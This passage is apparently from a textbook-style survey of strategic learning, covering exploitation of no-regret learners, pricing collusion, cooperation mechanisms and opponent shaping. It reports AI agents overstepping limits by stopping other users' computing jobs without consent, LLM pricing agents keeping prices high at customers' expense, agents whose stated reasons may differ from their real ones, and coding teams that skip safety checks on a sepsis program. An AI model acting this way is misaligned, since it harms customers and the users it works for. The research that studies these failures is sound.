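| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is the most an optimizer can get by committing first to one strategy, possibly a random one. In this game it is 0. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, which gives the optimizer −2. If it plays Bottom at most half the time, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays.

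Now suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, while the learner always picks the column with the highest total so far. During the first half, the learner picks Left, whose total rises to 5. Five rounds of Bottom bring that total back to 0, and the learner switches to Right, whose total is also 0. Middle starts the second half at −500 and reaches 0 only in the last round. The optimizer therefore earns 2 per round for about 495 rounds, or about 990 in all.

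The learner ends with a total of about 0, and no single column would have earned more, so it has no regret. Yet it would have earned 1 by choosing Middle in every round in which it chose Right. It makes this mistake because it judges each column by all past rounds, including 500 that are no longer informative.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls algorithms with this weakness mean-based. These algorithms, which include the multiplicative update and other standard methods, rarely pick an option whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best option's. Suppose a buyer's value for an item is 1 on half of the days, 2 on a quarter and 4 on a quarter. A fixed price of 1, 2 or 4 earns the seller an average of 1 a day, or 1,200 in total over 1,200 days. The seller can earn more by giving the item away for the first 600 days and then charging 4.

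The buyer's algorithm keeps a separate tally for each value. When the value is 4, buying never loses money. When the value is 2, the buyer gains 2 on each free day and loses 2 on each expensive one, so the tally stays positive until the end. When the value is 1, the gains of 1 and losses of 3 cancel out after 200 expensive days, and the buyer then stops buying at that value. The seller collects 4 on each of those 200 days and on about half of the remaining 400, for a total of 1,600. The seller can get almost the buyer's full value of 2,400 by offering more options and timing them carefully.

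This auction is unusual because it tempts buyers to bid more than the item is worth to them. If the buyer's algorithm never overbids, the seller can still earn 1,400 in this example by requiring a high bid at first and a lower one later. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the full extraction result to several mean-based buyers.

Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay 4 for something worth 2 is obviously foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan, because a buyer can't tell whether high prices are the new norm or a passing anomaly.

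### Swap regret as a defence

A learner can protect itself by keeping its swap regret low, which is a stricter standard than low ordinary regret. Swap regret measures how much the learner would have gained by consistently replacing each of its actions with another, such as playing Middle whenever it played Right. In the example, the learner's ordinary regret was 0, but its swap regret was about 495.

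Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an optimizer can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round against a learner whose swap regret per round goes to zero. Across all the rounds in which the learner played a given action b, the optimizer played some mix of its own actions. With no swap regret, b is close to a best response to that mix. The optimizer therefore did no better in those rounds than if it had committed to the mix in advance, and the Stackelberg value is the most that commitment can earn. If the learner has only two actions, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss, it is enough for the learner's ordinary regret per round to go to zero.

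*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which an optimizer can earn substantially more than the Stackelberg value.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build the defence from ordinary no-regret learners. Their algorithm runs one learner for each action and makes that learner responsible for the rounds that use the action. It chooses its probabilities so that the chance of consulting an action's learner equals the chance of playing that action. According to Hartline, the bound on regret with k actions is about √k times as large as the bound for an ordinary no-regret learner. With 100 actions, the algorithm needs about 100 times as many rounds to get the same guarantee.

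The defence is weaker when there are several learners. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers on an online marketplace whose owner sees far more data than they do. Even if every seller has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its strategy over time. The paper constructs algorithms that remove this gain whatever the owner's goals are, but the sellers must all use these algorithms, know one another's payoffs, and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that no fast method can remove the gain in all games unless Nash equilibria are easy to compute, which most researchers doubt.

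Several learners can also be harder to lead than one. Under mild conditions, an optimizer facing one learner can always get close to the Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimizer gets strictly less, because the learners may not settle on the Nash equilibrium the optimizer expected.

### Misinforming one's own agent

*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that a learner can also mislead the optimizer by behaving as if it had different payoffs. This leads the optimizer away from its best strategy while keeping the learner's own regret low. People can get a similar effect by giving their learning agents false information.

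In Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, each user tells a software agent a private fact, such as a production cost, and the agents then play against each other many times. In one of their examples, scaled up here to whole numbers, two firms choose how much to make, and the market price is 120 minus their combined output. Each unit costs either firm 60. The agents' average play approaches the unique Nash equilibrium for the costs the firms declare:

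| Declared costs | Outputs | Price | Real profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 and 400 |
| 45 and 60 | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 and 225 |
| 48 and 48 | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 and 288 |

The first firm gains by declaring 45, because its agent then produces more and the rival's agent learns to produce less. The lie lets the firm act like a Stackelberg leader, which commits to its output first. But the second firm can lie too. When each firm's declaration is a best response to the other's, both declare 48 and earn less than if they had been honest, while their customers pay less.

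Kolumbus and Nisan also give an example in which one player has a dominant strategy and misreporting leads to a better outcome for both players. They prove that a player with a dominant strategy has a reason to misinform its agent whenever it would do better by committing first, provided it has enough freedom in what it can declare.

Kolumbus and Nisan report that the usual advice about honesty in auctions reverses when people bid through learning agents. Users have a reason to lie to their agents in a second-price auction, even though truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for people who bid directly. In a first-price auction, where bidding truthfully is a mistake for people who bid directly, users should tell their agents the truth.

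Suppose Ann values an item at 10 and Ben values it at 8. In a second-price auction, Ann's agent learns to bid above 8 and wins. Ben's agent then earns nothing from any bid below Ann's, so nothing pushes its bids up to 8. If they stay spread evenly between 0 and 8, Ann pays 4 on average. Ben can win instead by telling his agent that the item is worth 12. His agent learns to outbid Ann's, whose losing bids might then be spread evenly between 0 and 10. Ben would pay 5 on average for an item worth 8 to him, and gain 3 a round instead of nothing.

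In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If Ann's agent bids much less than 8, Ben's agent can win at a profit, so it keeps bidding and the price stays near 8. Ben gains nothing by claiming a value of 12, since his agent would then pay about 10. Claiming 9 doesn't help Ann either, because her agent still has to beat 8.

The second-price auction is still strategyproof in any single round. But this only means that an honest bid is best when the other bids are fixed, and Ben's lie works by changing what Ann's agent learns to bid. A platform that offers bidding agents therefore can't assume that users will be honest with their agents just because the auction rewards honest bids.

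### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

When learning agents set prices, customers can be worse off even if no seller exploits another. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and co-authors simulated sellers of similar products that set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The sellers learned to charge well above the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other responded with a price war, and prices then gradually recovered.

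Researchers doubted that this would happen in real markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts the objections that such programs often need very long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Later studies found that the result depends on how the programs explore, how the market works and whether the sellers use the same algorithm.

Low regret doesn't rule out high prices, just as it didn't stop the options in a bandit problem from colluding against the platform. Suppose two sellers have no costs, may charge whole-dollar prices up to $10, and compete each day for one customer, who buys from the cheaper seller or picks at random if they tie. Competition should bring the price down to $1 or $2. But suppose both charge $10 on the same third of the days and $4 on the rest, so each earns $3 a day on average. A seller who always charged $9 would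 win only on the $10 days and average $3 a day, and one who always charged $3 would win every day and also earn $3. No other fixed price does better, so neither seller has any regret, even though the average price is $6.

A seller with no swap regret wouldn't accept this, because it could earn $9 instead of $5 on the $10 days by charging $9. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that in any correlated equilibrium of such a market, each seller earns at most the margin of one price step.

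They also tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 pairings, with ten runs of ten million periods each. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price, as did five of the seven with UCB. The clearest exception was UCB against itself, where prices stayed close to the maximum. Convergence was often slow, taking a median of 600,000 periods in markets where neither algorithm used the rival's prices.

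Language models don't need such long training. Sara Fish and co-authors had already found that they can keep prices high when sellers offer different products. Bichler and colleagues tested them in a more competitive market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In one design, the model sets a price every period after receiving the full price history, including its rival's prices. In the other, it receives a summary of its own results every 25 periods and assigns a probability to each possible price.

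Two agents of the first kind kept prices high, and customers got 15% of the total gains from trade. With two agents of the second kind, prices fell to near the competitive level and customers got 95%. To find out why, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with different products and ran each version five times. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level.

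The agents' written notes suggest an explanation. Agents with the full history often reasoned that a price cut could lead the rival to charge less later, and they sometimes turned down a profitable cut for that reason, although nobody had designed them to influence how a rival learns. Bichler and colleagues treat the notes with caution because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

Hiding rivals' prices doesn't reliably prevent high prices. In one run, an agent with the full history faced one that saw only summaries of its own results. The first kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge almost as much. The average price was 0.26, compared with a competitive level of about 0.11 and a maximum of 0.36.

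Sellers may adopt these agents even where prices stay low. Over 2,000 periods, the summary-based agent took 71–72% of total profit against each of four standard learners, mostly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. But a learner that uses its rival's prices can earn more than these agents. In one 300-period run, such a learner kept its price one or two steps below a full-history agent's and took 71% of the profit. The agent gave up its high price after about 200 periods.

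The evidence for high prices in mixed markets is thin, because each of those results comes from a single run of 300 periods. Three full-history agents kept undercutting one another and raising prices again, while a market with four held the maximum price from period 74 onwards. One run of each can't show whether the number of sellers made the difference. Earlier experiments were small too. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used three runs of 300 rounds to compare prompts that encourage collusion with prompts that encourage competition in a market with two GPT-4o agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real firms differ in their models, prompts and information. Firms may also differ in how much they care about future profits, and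 a seller that cares little about them has little reason to avoid a price war.

A regulator can't rely on reading the prompts, because the same model produced high or low prices depending on what information it received. Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole pricing system against different rivals and in different markets. Hartline links regulating collusion to regret guarantees, which suggests that a regulator could also calculate regret from sales records if it knew the sellers' costs and how customers respond to prices. In the example with prices of $10 and $4, ordinary regret would reveal nothing, but swap regret would show that each seller passed up $4 on every $10 day and $1 on every $4 day.

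## Rules that make cooperation pay

Sellers whose algorithms keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. In other settings, designers want agents to cooperate, for example by sharing a fishery or a computing budget without exhausting it. Each agent can gain by taking more than its share, so the designer may need to add a rule that makes cooperating more profitable.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each remove this advantage.

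### Repetition and reputation

Suppose the same two agents keep playing, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both cooperate until somebody defects, and then both defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If an agent defects now, it gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is ½ or more. With δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7. With δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4.

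The agents mustn't know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in that round, because nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Under permanent retaliation, one mistake also ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move, is more forgiving and requires the same minimum δ. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again gets 3 and 0 in those two rounds, instead of 2 and 2.

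Agents that meet a new partner every round can still punish defectors if they can see how a partner has treated others. Suppose everyone cooperates with partners who have a clean record and defects against the rest. If everyone can see every record, the calculation is the same as for repeated play. If partners see a defector's record only with probability q, the defector gets 1 from those who see it and 3 from those who don't, or 3 − 2q on average. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting if q × δ is ½ or more. With δ = 0.8, partners have to see the record at least 62.5% of the time.

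The record also has to show whether a defection was cheating or punishment. An agent that defects against a known cheater looks like a cheater to anyone who sees only that agent's moves. A full record therefore includes what the agent's past partners had done, what their partners had done, and so on.

### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that agents can let choose for them. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The table lists the row agent's payoff first:

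| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never gives an agent a lower payoff than defecting, and the payoff is 1 higher if the other agent also delegates. This holds even if the agents meet only once.

The agents could instead sign a contract under which a defector pays a cooperator 1.1:

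| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.1, 1.9 |
| **Defect** | 1.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, and if both cooperate, nobody pays anything. Any payment above 1 works, because an agent gains 1 by defecting. This contract needs both agents' consent, unlike the linear contracts an employer offers a worker. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that if each agent can only promise payments on its own, the agents still won't cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

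Some familiar remedies don't work here. Defecting still gives an agent a payoff 1 higher than cooperating if the agents merely talk beforehand, if one commits to a move first, or if an adviser recommends moves to both.

### A good equilibrium beside a bad one

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines known results on the four rules in one theorem. If a game has an outcome that every agent strictly prefers to a Nash equilibrium of that game, then under each rule the agents can get that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation require a high enough δ, and reputation also requires the full record.

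The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means following the strategy is a best response at every point in the game, even after somebody has deviated. In the proof, everyone aims for the better outcome and threatens to return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. Returning is rational because everyone plays a best response in the old equilibrium.

However, the theorem doesn't rule out worse equilibria. If the other agent always defects, an agent in a repeated game gets 0 in any round where it cooperates, and delegating to a mediator brings no gain. A contract has no effect if the other agent refuses to sign. Mutual defection can therefore remain an equilibrium under all four rules.

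### Six language models and four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested which outcome language models reach. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are those above.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep 1 unit or put it in a pot. The pot grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributor gets back only half of its own unit.
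- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both sellers get the lower price, but the cheaper seller gains a further 2 and the other loses 2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other until both charge 2.
- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, the investor gets 0 and the partner gets 20.

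For repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and the models saw the last three rounds. For mediators and contracts, each model first wrote a proposal. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. They played the game under the winning proposal, but a contract took effect only if every player accepted it. Each combination of models played three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

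In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games:

| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, full record | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

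Without a rule, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Reputation helped least, although in theory it can support as much cooperation as the other rules. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers with no record, so cooperating brought little reward. Giving the models more information about their partners' past partners made the results worse, perhaps because models handle long histories poorly.

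Contracts did better than mediation because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. One good proposal was often enough to win the vote, so not every model had to write a good contract. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the other players did.

The average payoff under contracts was high, but some results were unequal. In the public goods game, Claude averaged about 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Both figures have wide margins of error, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A contract can discourage defection, but it can also transfer money from a generous agent to the others.

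For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. Without a rule, GPT-4o lost points by cooperating, so it died out and the average payoff fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated with one another, and the average payoff rose to almost 1.

Cooperation under these three rules is therefore robust to one kind of change, in which users switch to whichever of the six models earns the most. But selection could only change how common these models were, not create new strategies. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents fine-tuned or built for these games to future research. Such an agent might learn to write contracts that look fair but aren't. The experiments also assume that contracts always bind and that mediators always do what they announced.

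### Incentives that agents learn to give

Designers don't have to write these rules themselves. Reinforcement-learning agents that each maximise their own reward often end up defecting, though some learning methods reach cooperation without an added rule. Designers can also let agents reward or penalise one another while they learn. In a method called LIO, each agent learns how much to reward others for their actions. In another, called MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value.

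Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that these methods can fail when the payoffs change in size but the dilemma stays the same. With the payoffs used here, MATE needs a token worth at least 1, but it would need one worth at least 10 if every payoff were ten times as large. In a prisoner's dilemma, LIO achieved cooperation with the original payoffs but did worse when the researchers rescaled them.

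The DRIVE method uses differences between rewards instead of fixed amounts. An agent that does at least as well as it expected announces its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the announced one, and both agents use this difference to adjust the rewards they learn from.

Suppose a defector gets 3, its partner gets 0, and these are also their averages. The defector announces 3 and the partner replies with −3. The defector then learns from a reward of 0 and the partner from a reward of 3. If both agents do the same thing, the difference is zero and their rewards don't change. Cooperating therefore gives a reward of 2, compared with 0 for defecting, when the partner cooperates, and 3, compared with 1, when the partner defects. Cooperating still gives the larger reward if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten.

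Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE favours cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, but not that learning agents will always reach it. In experiments with more complex games, it maintained cooperation as the rewards changed. However, the method relies on agents following the protocol. A defector that didn't report its reward of 3 would keep all of it, so robustness to changing rewards doesn't imply robustness to agents that misreport them.

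Learning agents can also make binding contracts to transfer rewards to each other, as in work by Andreas Haupt and co-authors that Tewolde and colleagues cite. Some versions rule out equilibria with a low total payoff, but may divide the gains unequally. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma where each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, one agent might propose that both cooperate, that the other pay it 0.9, and that any defector pay a large fine. The other agent accepts because it gets 1.1, compared with 1 if it refuses and both defect. The total payoff of 4 is the highest possible, but the proposer gets 2.9 of it.

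### Planners that learn how to share

A central planner can also learn a rule, such as how to divide a common resource. Suppose five people pay into a pool that doubles in size. If the planner divides it equally, someone who pays in 1 gets back only 0.4 from that contribution. If the planner divides it in proportion to what each person paid in, they get back 2. But people who can afford to contribute more also gain more, so proportional division can increase inequality.

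*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates these games on networks where each person belongs to several overlapping pools. People with too few resources can't contribute, so they can get stuck in poverty. The paper measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has almost everything.

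| Rule for dividing the pools | Share who cooperate | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | nearly 0 | – |
| Shares in proportion to contributions | about 0.5 | about 0.65 |
| Learned planner | nearly 1 | about 0.3 |

Oin and colleagues then turned what the planner had learned into a simpler rule that protects people with few connections from poverty, rewards contributions by people with a moderate number, and redistributes resources away from the best-connected. This rule worked almost as well as the planner and was more robust to changes in the network or the settings. The simulated people chose strategies by a fixed formula based on payoffs, so they never tried to manipulate the planner, for example by cutting connections to qualify for protection.

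A planner may also need to learn what the agents are like. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to infer agents' hidden skills and preferences from their behaviour and to practise on simulated agents. It did better than other learned planners at setting taxes, coordinating teams and choosing sites for facilities, and it needed less data. The agents responded to the current rule but didn't try to influence what the planner inferred, whereas real taxpayers might work less to look less skilled.

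In some research on social dilemmas, the players don't need an incentive to cooperate. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had an AI coding agent improve the instructions and tools that a language model uses to write programs for these games. In one game, ten players pick apples, which grow back only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning lowers that player's score. When the goal was to help the worst-off player, the coding agent added a cleaning rota. With one language model, the worst-off player's total rose from below −80 to 290, and the group's output was only 1% lower than when the goal was to maximize output. But a single program controls all ten players, so none of them can skip a turn. Gallego therefore treats this as coordination, not as an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

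### AI teams that share a goal

AI agents can also fail one another even when their interests don't conflict. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model and had the same goal. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

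Nobody could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 and discharging 73 costs $1,445 per patient. The researchers measured how many sepsis cases the program caught when one agent wrote it and when a manager divided the work among eight coding agents.

The team's program caught a smaller share of the cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore didn't predict how well a team would do on another.

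Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

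The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. All the models were versions of Claude, and most combinations of model and team design had about 30 runs.

### One agent for each user

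Agents that work for different people have more reason to interfere with each other. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five recent models. The teams did worse in all four settings, though the gap varied and was close to zero in some groups of scenarios.

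In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team achieved 30%, or 7% when the agents couldn't communicate. In larger teams, many agents never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

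GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because nobody else was setting priorities. Teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once they were given a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first.

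In another setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

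Payments or penalties might discourage agents from cancelling other users' jobs, but they wouldn't help an agent that hasn't read a message. The studies didn't test any of the four rules from the prisoner's dilemma, but they suggest that designers should first find out whether agents are acting against each other or just failing to coordinate.

### Weak enforcement and false identities

A contract deters defection only if somebody enforces it. As with audits of applicants, deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, and here that product must be more than 1. A payment of 1.1 must be enforced more than 91% of the time, and a payment of 2 more than half the time. If a defector can't pay more than the 3 it gained, no contract of this kind works when enforcement succeeds a third of the time or less. A mediator can also fail if it secretly favours one agent,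 because it can defect for that agent and cooperate for the other, who gets 0.

Reputation fails if agents can easily change their names. An agent that opens a new account after every defection always looks like a newcomer. If others cooperate with newcomers, it earns 3 in every round, however likely future rounds are. A fee for new accounts can prevent this. With δ = 0.8, a fee of 1.25 is enough, because a defector gains 1 now but has an 80% chance of having to pay the fee again, which cancels the gain on average.

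Honest newcomers also have to pay the fee. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that such burdens on newcomers are hard to avoid. In their model of a large population whose members can easily take new names, no equilibrium supports much more cooperation than one in which newcomers are treated poorly at first.

The same rules can help competing sellers sustain a cartel, whether through repetition, contracts or a pricing service that acts as a mediator. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among agents can harm people whose interests those agents ignore. A designer therefore has to count outsiders' payoffs before deciding whether to encourage cooperation.

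### When a fine replaces goodwill

Penalties can also weaken people's existing reasons to cooperate. Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine is a Price*, studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to stay after closing time if parents were late. After four weeks of observation, six of ten centres introduced a fine for lateness, with the other four as a comparison. According to a summary by the consulting firm Zviran, the fine was 10 shekels for arriving more than 10 minutes late. At the centres with fines, late arrivals roughly doubled from about 8 a week per centre. These centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness didn't fall back.

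One explanation is that the fine turned a favour into a service that parents could buy. Suppose an extra half-hour is worth 15 shekels to a parent, but the guilt of being late feels as bad as losing 20 shekels, so the parent comes on time. If a fine of 10 shekels removes the guilt, being late leaves the parent 5 shekels better off. A fine of 30 shekels would deter them even without the guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and inferred from the small fine that the consequences were mild. This could explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

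In *Is a Fine Still a Price* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues tested these ideas in a survey and got a different result. Fines deterred lateness, there was very little sign that they displaced social motives, and people returned to their earlier behaviour once the fines ended. The researchers note that a survey can't replace a field experiment, since people may not do what they say they would.

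A French city that fined late parents also got different results from the centres in Haifa. Its fines rose with how late parents were and how much they earned, and it could exclude children as a last resort. It also involved parents in the planning and explained that it was introducing the fines because lateness caused trouble for staff. These differences make it hard to tell whether the larger penalties or the appeal to goodwill mattered more.

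## Agents that learn to influence how others learn

Agents can sometimes learn to cooperate without contracts, mediators or fines. To do so, each has to consider how its behaviour affects what the others learn.

### Why independent learners drift to defection

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, each agent starts a round with 1, and an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other agent 2. If agents meet only once, or can't remember earlier rounds, an agent's choice doesn't affect how the other treats it later. Both then learn by trial and error that they get 1 more by defecting.

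Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, found one apparent exception. Two identical learners that start with optimistic estimates and explore in less than about 29% of rounds can keep cooperating most of the time. They do so only because they explore too little to discover that defecting gives a higher reward.

Memory makes it possible to reward cooperation, but independent learners often fail to do so. Suppose agent 2 cooperates in a share x of rounds, and agent 1 returns a fraction r of that cooperation. Ignoring the delay between rounds, their average payoffs are:

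- Agent 1: 1 + 2x − rx
- Agent 2: 1 + 2rx − x

Agent 2 gains by cooperating more if r is above ½. But if agent 1 treats x as fixed, returning cooperation only reduces its own payoff by rx, so agent 1 lowers r. Once r falls below ½, agent 2 learns to cooperate less, and both end up defecting. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), defection also prevails when learners ignore experience or care too little about the future.

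### Including the other agent's next step

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that corrects this mistake. It was the first example of opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its updates partly for their effect on the other agent's learning.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that determine the two agents' behaviour, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total payoffs. An ordinary "naive" learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while θ₂ stays fixed. LOLA assumes that the other agent is about to take a naive step of size η, and adds a second term:

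change in θ₁ = α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here α is the agent's own step size, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The second term is the product of how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes its behaviour and how much agent 1 can influence that change.

In the example, let x = 0.5, r = 0.4 and η = 0.5. The first term is −0.5, so on its own it would make agent 1 lower r. For the second term, agent 1 gains 2 − r = 1.6 per unit of x, and each unit of r adds 2 to agent 2's gain from cooperating, so the term is 0.5 × 1.6 × 2 = 1.6. The total is 1.1, so agent 1 raises r. In a one-shot game, agent 1 can't change what agent 2 gains by defecting, so the second term is zero and LOLA learns to defect too.

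Over 50 training runs of the repeated game, pairs of LOLA agents behaved like tit-for-tat players 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive pairs. Foerster and colleagues also tested mixed pairs, including a "second-order" agent that assumes its partner uses LOLA. The table adds 3 to their payoffs to match the ones used here:

| Pair | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
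| Naive and naive | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LOLA and naive | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Second-order and LOLA | 1.83 | 1.86 |

A naive agent gains by switching to LOLA whether its partner is naive or uses LOLA, but a LOLA agent doesn't gain by switching to the second-order method. These tests don't cover opponents that search more widely for ways to exploit LOLA.

### LOLA's faults and the repairs

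LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, which a competitor would normally keep secret. Agents can estimate them from observed behaviour, but this works less well. In a game where agents should leave each other's coins alone, LOLA agents with full access to each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. Agents using estimates did so about 60% of the time.

*COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is also inconsistent, because each agent assumes its opponent is a naive learner even when both use LOLA. Each agent then tries to shape the other's learning without accounting for being shaped itself. COLA instead trains update rules that are consistent with each other. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that LOLA can also move away from outcomes where ordinary learners would stay, and combines it with a more stable method.

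The third fault is extortion, in which an agent gets its partner to cooperate but keeps most of the gain. If agent 1 in the example holds r at 0.6, agent 2 learns to cooperate every time. Agent 1 then gets 2.4 and agent 2 gets 1.2, barely more than it would get from mutual defection. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that LOLA agents that predict many of each other's steps, instead of a few, try to extort each other and end up with low payoffs.

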